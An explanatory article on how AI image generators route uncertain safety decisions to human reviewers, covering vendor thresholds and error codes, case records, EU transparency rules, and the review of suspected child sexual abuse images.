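Microsoft grades text and images as safe, low, medium or high in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, the filters for text models that customers deploy through one of Microsoft's Azure services block anything graded medium or above. These grades measure how severe the content is, not how certain the software is about it. A sharp photograph of a moderately bloody wound, for example, may be an obvious "medium". A developer who sent every "medium" picture to a person would fill the queue with clear cases. Reviewers might never see the uncertain ones, such as a picture in which the software couldn't distinguish mud from blood.

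### Learning to defer

So far, reviewers have been assumed to have the same error rates on every kind of picture. In reality, they may be much better than the software at recognising that a picture is meant for a history lesson, but no better at spotting an obscure extremist symbol. Learning to defer trains the routing rule to account for these differences, using past cases to learn when the model should decide and when a person would do better.

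The teacher's request and a request containing a coded symbol might both score 0.20, even though reviewers judge medical scenes more accurately than coded symbols. In this example, reviewers miss 2% of violations in medical scenes and wrongly block 2% of permitted pictures. For coded symbols, they miss 40% of violations and wrongly block 5% of permitted pictures. Even if each review adds 3 to the expected loss, reviewing the teacher's request gives a total of 3.48, compared with 4 for refusing either request. Reviewing the coded-symbol request gives 11.20. A rule that uses only the score must treat both requests the same way, but a learned rule can send the teacher's request to a reviewer and refuse the other.

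*Predict Responsibly* (2017) used three types of decision-maker to compare learning to defer with rejection learning, in which a model passes cases on without adapting to the person who will receive them. For any share of cases passed on, the model that learned to defer was more accurate, and the best versions beat both the decision-maker alone and an ordinary classifier alone. They also balanced accuracy and fairness better, which could matter for a platform whose reviewers are harsher on some groups of users than on others.

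*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to train such a model by treating deferral as another choice with its own cost. Suppose the training data contain a permitted picture that a reviewer wrongly blocked. With the costs used here, allowing it would have cost 0, refusing it 5, and deferring it 6 (1 for the review and 5 for the mistake). For a violation that the reviewer caught, allowing it would have cost 100, refusing it 0, and deferring it 1. Training searches for the rule with the lowest average cost over many such examples.

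Searching for that rule directly is difficult because small changes to the model usually leave every decision the same, but occasionally flip one. Mozannar and Sontag therefore replaced the quantity to be minimised with a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, which extends the standard formula for training classifiers. They proved that the substitute is consistent, which roughly means that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it also leads to the rule that minimises the original quantity.

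The main obstacle for a platform is the data. It needs cases with both a reviewer's decision and a reliable correct answer, including cases outside the current review band, which reviewers normally never see. A rule trained on last year's reviewers may also suit this year's team badly. Researchers have since studied deferral to experts who vary (*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, 2026) and to several experts on a limited budget (*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, 2025). No image generator is known to use learning to defer for its safety reviews.

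### Amazon's published examples

The most detailed public settings for human review of images come from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its Rekognition software labels what a picture contains and gives each label a score from 0 to 100, which AWS describes as the model's confidence in its prediction. A companion service, Amazon Augmented AI, sends some pictures to human reviewers. AWS's *Reviewing inappropriate content with Amazon Augmented AI* lets the customer set the thresholds and gives one example rule. AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Rekognition* gives several more.

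| Label in the example | When a picture goes to a person |
|---|---|
| Graphic Male Nudity | Score from 90 to 99 |
| Graphic Female Nudity | Score from 80 to 99 |
| Any moderation label | Score of 75 or more |
| Graphic Male Nudity | Every score below 60, plus a random 5% of scores above 90 |
| Suggestive, with Female Swimwear or Underwear | "Suggestive" below 98 and the clothing label above 95 |

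These rules show developers how to write their own, and AWS doesn't recommend them as thresholds. They would be odd recommendations because, if the scores were calibrated probabilities of a violation and reviewers were perfect, a band from 0.80 to 0.99 would be right only for a platform that considered a wrong refusal 80 times as bad as a missed violation. In any case, Rekognition's scores concern what a picture shows, not whether it breaks a particular platform's rules.

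Sending reviewers a random 5% of the high-scoring pictures lets a developer find out how often the software's high scores are wrong. Resubmitting the same picture under the same settings doesn't change whether it is sampled, so a user can't escape a check by retrying. The swimwear rule looks for two labels that don't fit together, a high score for the clothing and a lower one for suggestiveness. This gives the reviewer a specific question to answer, which is whether the picture is suggestive.

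Rekognition does have one real default, which is to return only labels with scores of 50 or more unless the developer chooses another minimum. With that default, the rule for scores "below 60" would presumably catch only those from 50 to 60. If Rekognition's scores were probabilities, the default would also hide the entire band from 0.014 to 0.25. A developer who fears missed violations much more than wrong refusals would have to lower the minimum before setting a review threshold.

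The threshold also doesn't determine whether the review is inline, which depends on how the developer programs the app. Rekognition reports at once that a picture needs review, but the reviewer's answer arrives later in the customer's storage, so the app has to withhold the picture in the meantime. The customer also chooses the reviewers, who can be its own staff, an outside firm that AWS has vetted, or workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. These groups may have considerably different error rates, which would call for different thresholds.

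These examples may become less relevant, because AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* announced that the service would close to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features.

### Google's image filters

Google publishes filter levels for its image generators but no numerical cut-offs. For Imagen, its older family of image models, Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists three levels of strictness, with the middle one as the default. *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* says Google blocks responses above "designated confidence scores" for certain attributes, but doesn't give the scores. One sample response in those guidelines shows a picture that passed the filters with a violence score of 0.2. The sample only illustrates the response format, so it doesn't establish the threshold.

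Developers would have struggled to build a review band on Imagen's scores because Google rounded them to one decimal place. Scores from 0.05 to 0.15 appeared as 0.1, so the band from 0.036 to 0.12 would have appeared as 0.0 or 0.1. Google also withheld the scores of blocked pictures, so developers could not check whether those pictures really were violations. Imagen's settings are now mostly of historical interest. Google's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* warned that all Imagen models would shut down as early as 17 August 2026 and told developers to move to Gemini image models.

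For Gemini models from version 2.5 onwards, the adjustable filters are off by default, although built-in protections against the worst material always apply. Google lists hate, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit content as the adjustable categories for images. None is specifically for violence, so a developer may have no setting that clearly applies to an image of a wounded soldier. Google notes that the model itself can also refuse a prompt, usually with a text reply. A developer can't change these refusals by adjusting a filter's threshold.

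A developer could still build a review band on top of these filters. Google recommends a setting called BLOCK_NONE to developers who run their own moderation, because it returns the ratings without blocking anything. The app could then hold every picture with a "medium" probability for a person to review. But Google doesn't publish the score at which "low" becomes "medium". In its sample responses for text models, 0.23 counts as negligible, 0.72 as medium and 0.95 as high. If the image filters used similar boundaries, the teacher's 0.20 would be negligible, and even the strictest probability filter would let her request through. Under the cost calculation, the same score led to a refusal when there were no reviewers, because a missed violation counted as twenty times worse than a wrong refusal.

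Such a band also works only if the ratings arrive. In *Safety Filters not working for gemini-2.5-flash-image*, a post on Google's developer forum, Yash0314 reported that the strictest settings failed to stop borderline explicit pictures and that the safety ratings came back empty, although an older text model flagged the same input. This is one developer's account of a model that Google has since deprecated, and the reply suggested only trying other thresholds. Still, an app that sends pictures rated "medium" to a person needs a rule for pictures with no rating, or it will allow them all by default.

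We found no numerical threshold for human review for Microsoft, Synthesia, OpenAI, Stability AI, Midjourney, Civitai or Higgsfield. Without one, an outsider who sees that a generator refused the teacher's request can't tell whether the company considers wrong refusals a minor problem, has too few reviewers, or uses a classifier whose scores are too high.

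## What reason codes are used, and how is a reviewer's decision recorded?

When the history teacher's request for an image of a wounded soldier goes to a reviewer, the platform can attach four codes to it. The codes are easy to confuse because the same word, such as "violence", can appear in more than one.

- The policy category is the rule that the classifier suspects the request of breaking. Hers is graphic violence.
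- The escalation reason is why a person received the case. Her score of 0.20 fell inside the review band.
- The finding is what the reviewer concluded. Her reviewer decides that the request involves an injury but that the policy permits it for a history lesson.
- The user message is what the platform tells her, for example that it can't make the picture.

A platform loses information if it stores the reason code and the reviewer's decision in the same field. If the reviewer replaces "graphic violence" with "permitted", nobody can later count how often the violence classifier held harmless requests for review.

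### What the classifier suspects

OpenAI publishes the 13 categories that its moderation model for developers can detect. Only six of them work on pictures.

| Category | What it covers | Accepts images? |
|---|---|---|
| harassment | Harassing language towards anyone | No |
| harassment/threatening | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm | No |
| hate | Hatred based on race, religion, disability and similar traits | No |
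| hate/threatening | Such hatred with violence or serious harm | No |
| illicit | Advice on committing illicit acts | No |
| illicit/violent | Such advice with references to violence or getting a weapon | No |
| self-harm | Content that depicts or encourages self-harm | Yes |
| self-harm/intent | A person's statement that they are harming themselves or mean to | Yes |
| self-harm/instructions | Instructions for self-harm, or encouragement to do it | Yes |
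| sexual | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services | Yes |
| sexual/minors | Sexual content that includes someone under 18 | No |
| violence | Death, violence or physical injury | Yes |
| violence/graphic | The same in graphic detail | Yes |

If a developer submits a picture without text, the model returns a score of 0 for the seven text-only categories. Suppose the teacher's finished picture shows a wounded German soldier with a swastika on his armband. The hate score would be 0 because the model never checked the picture for hate, but a reviewer could easily mistake that for a clean result. A platform should record "not checked" instead. It can do so automatically, because OpenAI also returns a list of the input types that each score applies to. (For suspected child sexual abuse images, OpenAI has a separate classifier that only approved organisations can use.)

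OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and suggests using them in audit trails and human-review queues. The categories are therefore a starting point for a reviewer.

### What the user learns after a block

OpenAI's image generators return the error code "moderation_blocked" when a safety check stops a request. According to OpenAI, the error may also give the stage at which the block occurred (input, output or, rarely, unknown) and broad categories such as violence. The company withholds the classifier's internal labels and scores. If the teacher's app received "output" and "violence", its developer would know that the system had allowed her prompt but blocked the resulting picture.

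*API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a developer's request for six pictures of a gothic-themed aerobics show, which returned none. The error included a request number, the output stage, the category "sexual" and an address for reporting mistakes. It listed the category under "safety_violations", which makes a classifier's suspicion look like a finding, although nothing in the error indicates that a person had seen the pictures. The developer also reported that a request for several pictures sometimes returns fewer, with no error for the missing ones. Some blocked pictures may therefore have no reason code.

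The code Google returns depends on which part of the system declined the request. When a Gemini model itself refuses, Google returns the finish reason STOP. Firebase's *FinishReason*, a reference page for developers who build apps with Google's models, defines STOP as "Model finished successfully and stopped." A developer who counted only error codes would record the refusal of the teacher's request as a success.

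If a safety filter blocks the finished picture instead, the finish reason is IMAGE_SAFETY, IMAGE_PROHIBITED_CONTENT or a similar code. Firebase defines IMAGE_SAFETY as a stop because the generated images contain safety violations. It says only that IMAGE_OTHER means generation stopped because of some "other miscellaneous issue", so a developer who receives that code can't tell whether safety was the reason. Firebase notes that these values match the ones in Google's general programming interface, so developers who don't use Firebase can receive them too.

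Google may also return a more specific numeric support code. The table shows what the app's developer might receive if a generator blocked the teacher's request because of violent content.

| Company | Prompt blocked | Finished picture blocked | Category given? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "moderation_blocked", stage "input" | "moderation_blocked", stage "output" | Sometimes, in broad terms |
| Google, Gemini | A blocked reason, possibly with code 61493863 | IMAGE_SAFETY or similar, possibly with code 56562880 | If a support code comes with it |
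| Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models | "Request Moderated" | "Content Moderated" | No |

### Appealing against a vague code

Katje's *The safety checks are a bit too strict*, a thread on Google's developer forum, shows how much work a vague code can cause. Katje's app was supposed to make new pictures of a fictional character from a reference picture of a woman in a T-shirt and shorts, but Google returned the code IMAGE_OTHER. The app had a button for generating explanations of failures with an AI model. Its first suggestions were that the character shared her name with a public figure, and that clutching her stomach in laughter might look like distress. A later explanation was that the request called for four views of her in a single picture.

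Leaving out the name didn't help. The same app had accepted about 95% of pictures, and two of Katje's other apps accepted the picture this one refused. The AI model was apparently guessing, since nothing in the thread suggests it could see the filter's actual reason. This is one user's account, but anyone who gets the same code has the same problem.

If the teacher received IMAGE_OTHER, she wouldn't know what to put in an appeal. She could explain that the picture is for a lesson, that the soldier is nobody in particular, or that she owns the photograph she uploaded. Each explanation addresses a different objection, and she might use her only appeal on the wrong one.

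A more specific label can still leave the reason for a block unclear. In *Nano Banana Pro*, another thread on Google's forum, people who sell or design lingerie and swimwear complained that IMAGE_SAFETY blocks were stopping ordinary catalogue pictures. Nobody has verified their accounts, but even if they are right, the code alone doesn't show whether the clothing, the pose or the model's apparent age triggered the block.

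A developer can learn more from a support code than from IMAGE_OTHER, but only by looking it up in Google's table of codes. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer asked for a close-up of "John Smith's determined face" and got a message about breaking Google's usage guidelines, along with the number 29310472. The table lists this number as a suspected celebrity in the prompt, so the developer could change the name or argue that this John Smith is fictional. Three of Google's support codes stand for "Other", so looking up the number doesn't always help.

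Platforms have a reason to be vague, because a detailed explanation can help someone who wants a forbidden picture adjust the next prompt. OpenAI advises most apps to keep the main message generic and use the details for developer logs, support work and light hints. Withholding the exact score is sensible, since a user could otherwise lower it step by step. But the category, the stage and a case number would reveal little, and the teacher needs them to appeal. OpenAI has at least moved toward giving more detail. An older error that a user posted in *DALL-E API* had empty message and code fields.

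### Why a person receives the case

Companies publish little about their reasons for escalation. Microsoft gives two for its Azure monitoring, low confidence and an unavailable AI reviewer. These need separate codes because an outage is unrelated to the image. If a platform recorded both as "uncertain", a day-long outage would look like a surge in difficult requests.

Other reasons for review need their own codes. One is a conflict between two checks. For example, the teacher's prompt might score 0.05 while the finished picture scores 0.60. She might also appeal, or the platform might pick her request at random to check its software, as one of Amazon's example rules does with 5% of high-scoring pictures. Random checks are especially important to label because they give an unbiased sample of the group they are drawn from only if they are kept separate from cases that software selected as suspicious.

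A case can have several escalation reasons, and the platform should keep them all, but it may not want to show them to the reviewer right away. A reviewer who knows that a case is an appeal may look for a mistake, while one who knows that it is a random check may expect it to be harmless. For cases used to measure errors, the platform can reveal the reasons after the reviewer has entered a finding.

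### What the reviewer does

The reviewer needs to see the prompt, any uploaded picture, the finished image if there is one, and the part of the policy that might apply. Earlier messages can matter too, for example if a teacher has asked for help with a lesson plan.

Microsoft's reviewers follow written guidelines when they confirm or correct the software's label. For the teacher's request, reviewers might have to check whether the prompt calls for exposed organs, whether it treats suffering as entertainment, and whether it has a clear educational purpose.

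The reviewer should record separately whether the picture belongs in the category and whether the rules forbid it. The teacher's request involves a wounded soldier, so the violence label is right, but the policy permits the picture. If the reviewer's only button were "classifier was wrong", the platform might later train its classifier to label pictures of wounded soldiers as non-violent.

A reviewer also needs a way to record "cannot decide", because otherwise a guess goes into the record as a firm decision. This option should have two versions, one for an unclear picture, which then gets a closer look, and one for an unclear policy, which goes to someone who can interpret it.

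Adobe (2026) describes such a route in its transparency report for 2025. In complex cases, moderators can consult their managers or refer the matter to legal and policy teams, which may ask specialists inside or outside the company. The report covers content on services such as Behance, where artists display their work, and doesn't describe a similar route for refused prompts in Adobe's image generator, Firefly.

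Unfinished cases need a status too. Adobe counted 1,275 appeals concerning Behance. It upheld its original decision in 246 and reversed it in 611. It reported no partial reversals and no cases that ended without a decision, which leaves 418 appeals with no outcome in the table. These may still have been open at the end of the year, but the table doesn't show whether they were.

### Access and training

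The platform also has to control who can open a case. Requiring a manager's approval, as Microsoft does, is safer than giving every reviewer permanent access to everything, and the requests could also provide a log of who looked at what. The delay from waiting for approval matters little in an investigation of possible abuse, but it would be a serious problem if the teacher were waiting for her picture.

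Microsoft's *Reviewer training* describes how the company prepares its moderators in general, without singling out those who review Azure material. Moderators learn the company's policies and the reasoning behind them, and get more coaching as laws and types of harm change. This reasoning should help them judge pictures that a rule's writers didn't foresee. For example, a reviewer who knows that a gore rule exists to stop people from enjoying cruelty has some basis for judging a picture of a field hospital.

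Microsoft periodically checks decisions for consistency and gives extra training to specialised teams that handle severe harms, such as child sexual exploitation. It offers reviewers counselling and builds well-being options into their software. The company doesn't say how long the training takes or how often reviewers pass the consistency checks, so outsiders can't judge how well the programme works.

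### A complete record for the teacher's request

The example record below assumes a platform that holds uncertain requests for human review and uses the review band calculated earlier for reviewers who make some mistakes. For each field, the right-hand column gives a question that someone may later need to answer using that field.

| Field | Entry | Later question |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | 204817 | Which decision is the teacher appealing? |
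| Checkpoint | Prompt, before generation | Which of the three checks held her up? |
| Material shown | Prompt and one earlier message; no upload | What did the reviewer know? |
| Classifier version | Violence classifier 4.2 | Did errors rise after an update? |
| Policy version | Violence policy 7 | Was the decision right under the rules of the day? |
| Filter setting | Default | Would another app have treated her differently? |
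| Suspected category | Graphic violence | Which kinds of request cause the most false positives? |
| Score | 0.20 | How many cases with this score really break the rules? |
| Thresholds in force | Review from 0.014 to 0.25 | Should the review band be wider or narrower? |
| Escalation reason | Score inside the review band | Can this case count towards a random sample? |
| Finding | Injury present; permitted for education | Was the classifier wrong, or is the policy too vague? |
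| Action | Generate the picture, then check it as usual | What happened to her request? |
| Reviewer role | General reviewer, number 31 | Do some teams make more mistakes than others? |
| Times | Queued 10:14:06, opened 10:21:40, decided 10:22:35 | How long do cases wait, and how long does a review take? |
| Second opinion | Another reviewer, who hadn't seen the finding, agreed | How often do reviewers disagree? |
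| User message | "A reviewer approved your request" | What did she know when she decided whether to appeal? |

The times show that the teacher waited seven and a half minutes for a review that took 55 seconds. If the platform recorded only when the case arrived and when it closed, it couldn't tell whether it needed more reviewers or clearer guidelines.

A version number has to identify one particular version. Developers can call OpenAI's moderation model by the name "omni-moderation-latest", but OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. A platform that recorded only "latest" couldn't tell next year which model had produced the score in the teacher's case. Recording a dated name, such as "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", avoids the problem.

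The record of a reviewer's decision should include the filter setting because developers can change it. Black Forest Labs, for example, lets them choose a tolerance from 0 (strictest) to 6, with 2 as the default.

When someone changes a decision, the platform should add an entry instead of overwriting the old one. Suppose the check on the finished picture blocks it, and the teacher successfully appeals. The record should then contain the approval of the prompt, the block and the reversal, each with its own time and policy version. If only the last entry survived, the record would not show that the picture had been blocked.

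### What the EU requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for companies that carry or store other people's content. Its Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. When such a service restricts a user's content or account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must normally send the user a statement of reasons containing:

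- what the restriction is, and where and for how long it applies
- the facts behind the decision, including whether it followed a complaint about the content
- whether the service used automated means to find the content or make the decision
- the law or contract term it relied on, and why the content breaks it
- how the user can challenge the decision

IMAGE_OTHER alone would fall well short of this. "moderation_blocked" with the category "sexual" would too, because it leaves out which term the picture breaks and why. Most of the fields in the teacher's record, however, could be used directly in such a statement.

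Online platforms, meaning hosts that also spread users' content to the public, have further duties unless they are small. They must let users complain. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on those complaints, and software alone can't make them. Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database. According to the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*, the database has used the same categories as companies' transparency reports since 1 July 2025.

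*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) contains the standard templates for those reports. They apply to medium-sized and large providers of intermediary services, including hosts, and to very large online platforms regardless of company size. Providers must count their own-initiative restrictions by category and type, and state how many followed detection by software alone. They must also report the number, outcome and median handling time of complaints, and accuracy figures for their automated tools.

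The European Commission's categories don't suit the teacher's picture, because those under violence cover coordinated harm, incitement, human exploitation and two kinds of trafficking, but not graphic injury. If a gallery removed her picture of a soldier for gore, it would probably have to choose "Not captured by any other sub-category" and add its own description. A catch-all category can hide the reasons for many decisions. The summary of Adobe's report, which uses the company's own categories, puts all 2,405 own-initiative actions on Frame.io, its video collaboration service, under "Other". A platform therefore needs detailed internal codes and a fixed rule for converting each one to an EU category.

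The templates also have no field for why a person became involved in a decision. They separate measures that software took alone from the rest, so cases reviewed because of low confidence, an appeal or a random check would all end up in the same total. Only very large platforms must report how many moderators they have and describe how they train and support them.

### Does a refused private picture count?

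The DSA applies most clearly if the teacher posts her picture in a public gallery and the site takes it down. The site must give her reasons because it stored her content at her request and then restricted it. If a service that stores her prompts and pictures suspends her account because of them, it probably has to give her reasons too.

It is much more doubtful that Article 17 covers a single refusal in a private session, because the article concerns information that the user provides. The teacher wrote the prompt, but the generator makes the picture, and refusing to make one removes nothing that she had stored. It also isn't obvious that a generator counts as a hosting service while producing an image, although the same company may be a host when it keeps her earlier pictures in her account.

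The opposing argument is that a photograph the teacher uploads for editing is information she provided, which the service may refuse to process. According to the European Commission, the reporting rules also cover limits on users' ability to provide information through a service and "other related restrictions of the service". That wording is broader than Article 17's, so a refused upload might belong in a company's annual statistics without entitling the teacher to an explanation.

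Adobe's report doesn't settle the question. Firefly appears in none of the tables in its summary, but that doesn't show that Adobe considers Firefly exempt, because at least some of the tables leave out products without cases. Whatever the law turns out to require, a platform that already keeps a record like the teacher's could send her proper reasons with little extra work.

### How long to keep the record

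A platform that immediately deletes the teacher's prompt protects her privacy, but if she appeals the next day, nobody can review what she asked for. The request number in OpenAI's error message is useful only while the company keeps a record under that number. If the platform keeps everything for years, it accumulates private photographs and descriptions of illnesses that an intruder could steal or an employee could misuse.

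EU rules help with only part of this. The European Commission requires companies to keep their transparency reports public for at least five years, but those reports contain totals, not individual prompts. For platforms that must handle complaints, the DSA gives users at least six months to complain about a decision. A platform could keep the teacher's prompt and picture for that period, or until it closes her complaint, and then delete them but keep the codes, scores, versions and times.

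After that, an auditor could still find out how long she waited and whether the platform applied its thresholds correctly, but not whether the reviewer was right about the picture. Microsoft's automated review of flagged material has a similar limit. Its abuse-monitoring system doesn't store the prompts and outputs that the AI reviewer examines, so an auditor couldn't use that system to check the AI's verdicts against the originals.

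Keeping a small random sample for longer, under tighter access, would let auditors re-examine some decisions in full. The platform could leave uploaded photographs out of the sample to protect the people in them, but auditors then could not check how well reviewers handle uploads.

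## How are suspected images of child sexual abuse reviewed?

When an image generator's software flags a picture as possible child sexual abuse material (CSAM), it blocks the picture at once. A trained person then decides whether to report it to the authorities and what to do about the account. Unlike the history teacher's picture of a wounded soldier, a confirmed abuse image cannot be released, because possessing one is a crime in most countries. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, add that these images harm the child again each time someone sees them.

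The software can also be wrong. A father might upload a photograph of his toddler in a paddling pool and ask the generator to remove a stranger from the background. If the software mistakes the photograph for CSAM and blocks it, he loses an edit, but if the company wrongly reports him, he may have to explain himself to the police. Because a wrongful report does much more harm than a wrongful block, the two actions call for different thresholds. A platform can block at a fairly low score, as long as a person checks the picture before anyone reports the father or closes his account.

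### Known images and new ones

Software finds known abuse images by hash matching. It converts each upload into a hash, a short digital fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of images that specialists have verified. OpenAI's developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, recommends perceptual hashes, which can still identify a resized or compressed picture. Organisations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, supply the lists of hashes.

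A match leaves little doubt about what the picture shows, because a person has already examined the original. Unrelated pictures occasionally have similar fingerprints, and a list can include an image by mistake, but a reviewer can usually resolve either problem quickly.

Hash matching can't find an abuse image that nobody has added to a list. Image generators make new pictures, so matching is useful mainly for checking uploads, and a classifier is needed for everything else.

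*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to build a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A developer can train a model on confirmed CSAM, with help from an organisation that may lawfully hold it. Or it can combine a nudity detector with software that estimates age, which avoids training on illegal images. The combined method can miss abuse if the child's face is hidden or the nudity isn't explicit. It might also wrongly flag a photo of a toddler in a paddling pool, because the child is very young and barely dressed. François and colleagues say that buyers usually can't find out which method a vendor uses.

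With either method, a reviewer may have to decide questions that a hash match would already have settled, such as whether the person is under 18 and whether the picture is sexual. The classifier's output may not help much. Hive's *CSAM Detection* describes a classifier, built with the child-safety non-profit Thorn, that returns a confidence score between 0 and 1. The reviewer can't tell from a middling score whether the uncertainty is about the person's age or about what is happening in the picture.

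### Which picture does a reviewer see first?

Google's Content Safety API, a service that other companies can use to check images and videos, gives each file a review priority. A higher priority means the file is more likely to contain child sexual abuse material. A platform can sort its queue by priority so that reviewers see the most likely cases first.

Suppose the software has flagged 500 pictures, 20 of which show abuse, and the reviewers can check 100 today. If they work in order of arrival, they will find about four of the 20. If sorting puts 15 of the 20 among the first 100, they will find 15. They still have to check the other 400 pictures later, but fewer abuse images wait overnight.

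Reviewing the highest-scoring images first makes more sense here than it does for ordinary doubtful requests, where it is a poor approach. A person has to review even an obvious case before the company reports it, and a report on a new image may lead investigators to a child who is still in danger.

But priority measures only likelihood, so an image from decades ago could receive the same priority as one taken yesterday. A platform therefore needs a separate way to move urgent cases to the front, for example when messages in the account suggest that the abuse is continuing. In such cases, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), the company's staff investigate further and send NCMEC an additional report for priority handling.

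### What companies say they do

Runway, which makes AI video and image tools, describes the simplest arrangement. It checks everything users upload against lists of known abuse images and runs a classifier to find new ones. According to *Our Approach to Child Safety* (McDowell, 2026), Runway manually reviews all flagged content and reports all confirmed CSAM to NCMEC. The company made 516 reports in 2025. Its policy also provides for permanently banning anyone who breaks the rule.

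The number of reports doesn't show how accurate the software was, because Runway doesn't say how many pictures it flagged. If each report concerned one picture and the software flagged 600, reviewers confirmed 86% of them. If it flagged 5,160, reviewers confirmed 10% and also looked at more than 4,600 pictures belonging to people like the father.

Adobe also has people check matches with known images before it reports them. OpenAI said in 2025 that its trained experts review material only when a classifier has flagged possible abuse. This limits how many private pictures they see, but images the classifier misses won't reach them by this route. The company said that it reported every instance of CSAM, including requests for it, and immediately banned the accounts. It could therefore report someone for a written prompt even if the generator had refused to make an image.

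OpenAI added a milder response in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will interrupt attempts to find abusive material with a warning and direct the user to specialist help. OpenAI will also remove the conversation and pause access for 24 hours. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities. It isn't clear how this fits with the earlier promise of an immediate ban and report. OpenAI may intend the warning for people who search for such material and still apply the stricter rule to those who upload it.

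These are the companies' own accounts, and their totals can't be used to rank them because a company that searches harder will report more. ROOST, which develops free safety software, notes in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that a small group of companies makes the overwhelming majority of reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. It warns that these figures reflect how much companies detect and report, not how much abuse takes place.

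### What US law requires

US law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires online service providers to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they have actual knowledge of it, but doesn't require them to search for it. It is less clear whether a classifier's score gives a company actual knowledge before anyone has looked at the image.

For a year after making a report, a company must preserve what it reported. So if OpenAI removes a flagged conversation from ChatGPT and reports it, the company can't delete its own copy during that year.

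OpenAI's guide tells developers to report as much information as possible along with the image, such as the user's internet address and device number, so that NCMEC can send the report to the right jurisdiction and investigators can identify the suspect. The CyberTipline form lets the company record whether it viewed the entire file.

That last entry can determine whether the police need a warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company employee has already looked at a picture, the police can generally look at the same picture without a warrant. If only software has examined it, a court may treat opening the file as a new search.

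In United States v. Wilson (2021), Google's software matched four email attachments with known abuse images, and the company reported them without any employee opening them. An investigator then viewed them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that he needed one. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had accepted warrantless viewing after hash matches in earlier cases, so whether investigators need a warrant depends partly on where the case is heard.

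All three cases involved known images. If a classifier flags a new picture, its maker may be the only person who has seen it, so the argument for opening it without a warrant is presumably weaker. A reviewer who opens the file and accurately records doing so may save investigators the time needed to get a warrant. In the case record, the platform should keep the entry about opening the file separate from the reviewer's finding, because "confirmed" alone doesn't show whether the reviewer saw the whole file or relied on the software's match.

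### OpenAI's classifier and its model card

OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its CSAM image classifier on 16 November. A model card explains what an AI model is for, how its developer tested it and where it performs badly. ROOST, which connected its review software to the classifier for the launch, calls this the first model card for a CSAM classifier.

OpenAI estimated from a test on user-uploaded images that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. As a hypothetical example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. The share of flagged images that showed abuse would rise from 10% to about 19%, which agrees with the company's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. The comparison alone doesn't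 establish how many abusive images both tools missed.

Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results of their own, according to Newsroom America:

- At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM.
- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

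These figures measure different things. The 72% is the precision for only the most likely cases, so it doesn't show what reviewers would find further down the queue. The share of flags that lead to a ban depends on a company's rules as well as on the software. The 90% is the recall for drawings and animations only.

The classifier's performance also varies with the child's race and age. Rodriguez and colleagues, citing the card, report that its main signal flagged about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. They caution that this gap will appear in practice only if the test images resemble real ones, and that American racial categories are a poor measure of physical appearance. ROOST adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not yet tested it on video.

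Reviewers who see only flagged pictures can't catch abuse images that the system fails to flag. A platform could lower its threshold for flagging, but reviewers would then have to look at more innocent family photographs.

The card also explains why precision in a test can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. This could happen, for example, with a hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags one in 1,000 other images.

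| | Test set | Ordinary uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse images | 1,000 | 100 |
| Other images | 1,000 | 999,900 |
| Abuse images flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Other images flagged | 1 | About 1,000 |
| Precision | 99.9% | About 8% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns, but precision falls because abuse images are much rarer among ordinary uploads. A developer who read only the test result might hire one reviewer and report every flag without checking it. On ordinary traffic, about eleven of every twelve of those reports would be wrong.

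OpenAI approves an organisation to use the classifier only if it has a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material*, citing a report by The Hill, says that the company won't provide it to individual developers without training in this kind of review. According to OpenAI's moderation guide, approved developers must send each image to the classifier in a separate request, rather than getting the score along with a generated answer as they can with the ordinary moderation model. An app that checks finished pictures must therefore hold each one back until the classifier responds.

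### The strain on reviewers

Looking at large numbers of traumatic images can damage people's mental health. Rodriguez and colleagues write that one benefit of child-safety classifiers is that they protect investigators from this harm, because software can sort material that investigators would otherwise have to open.

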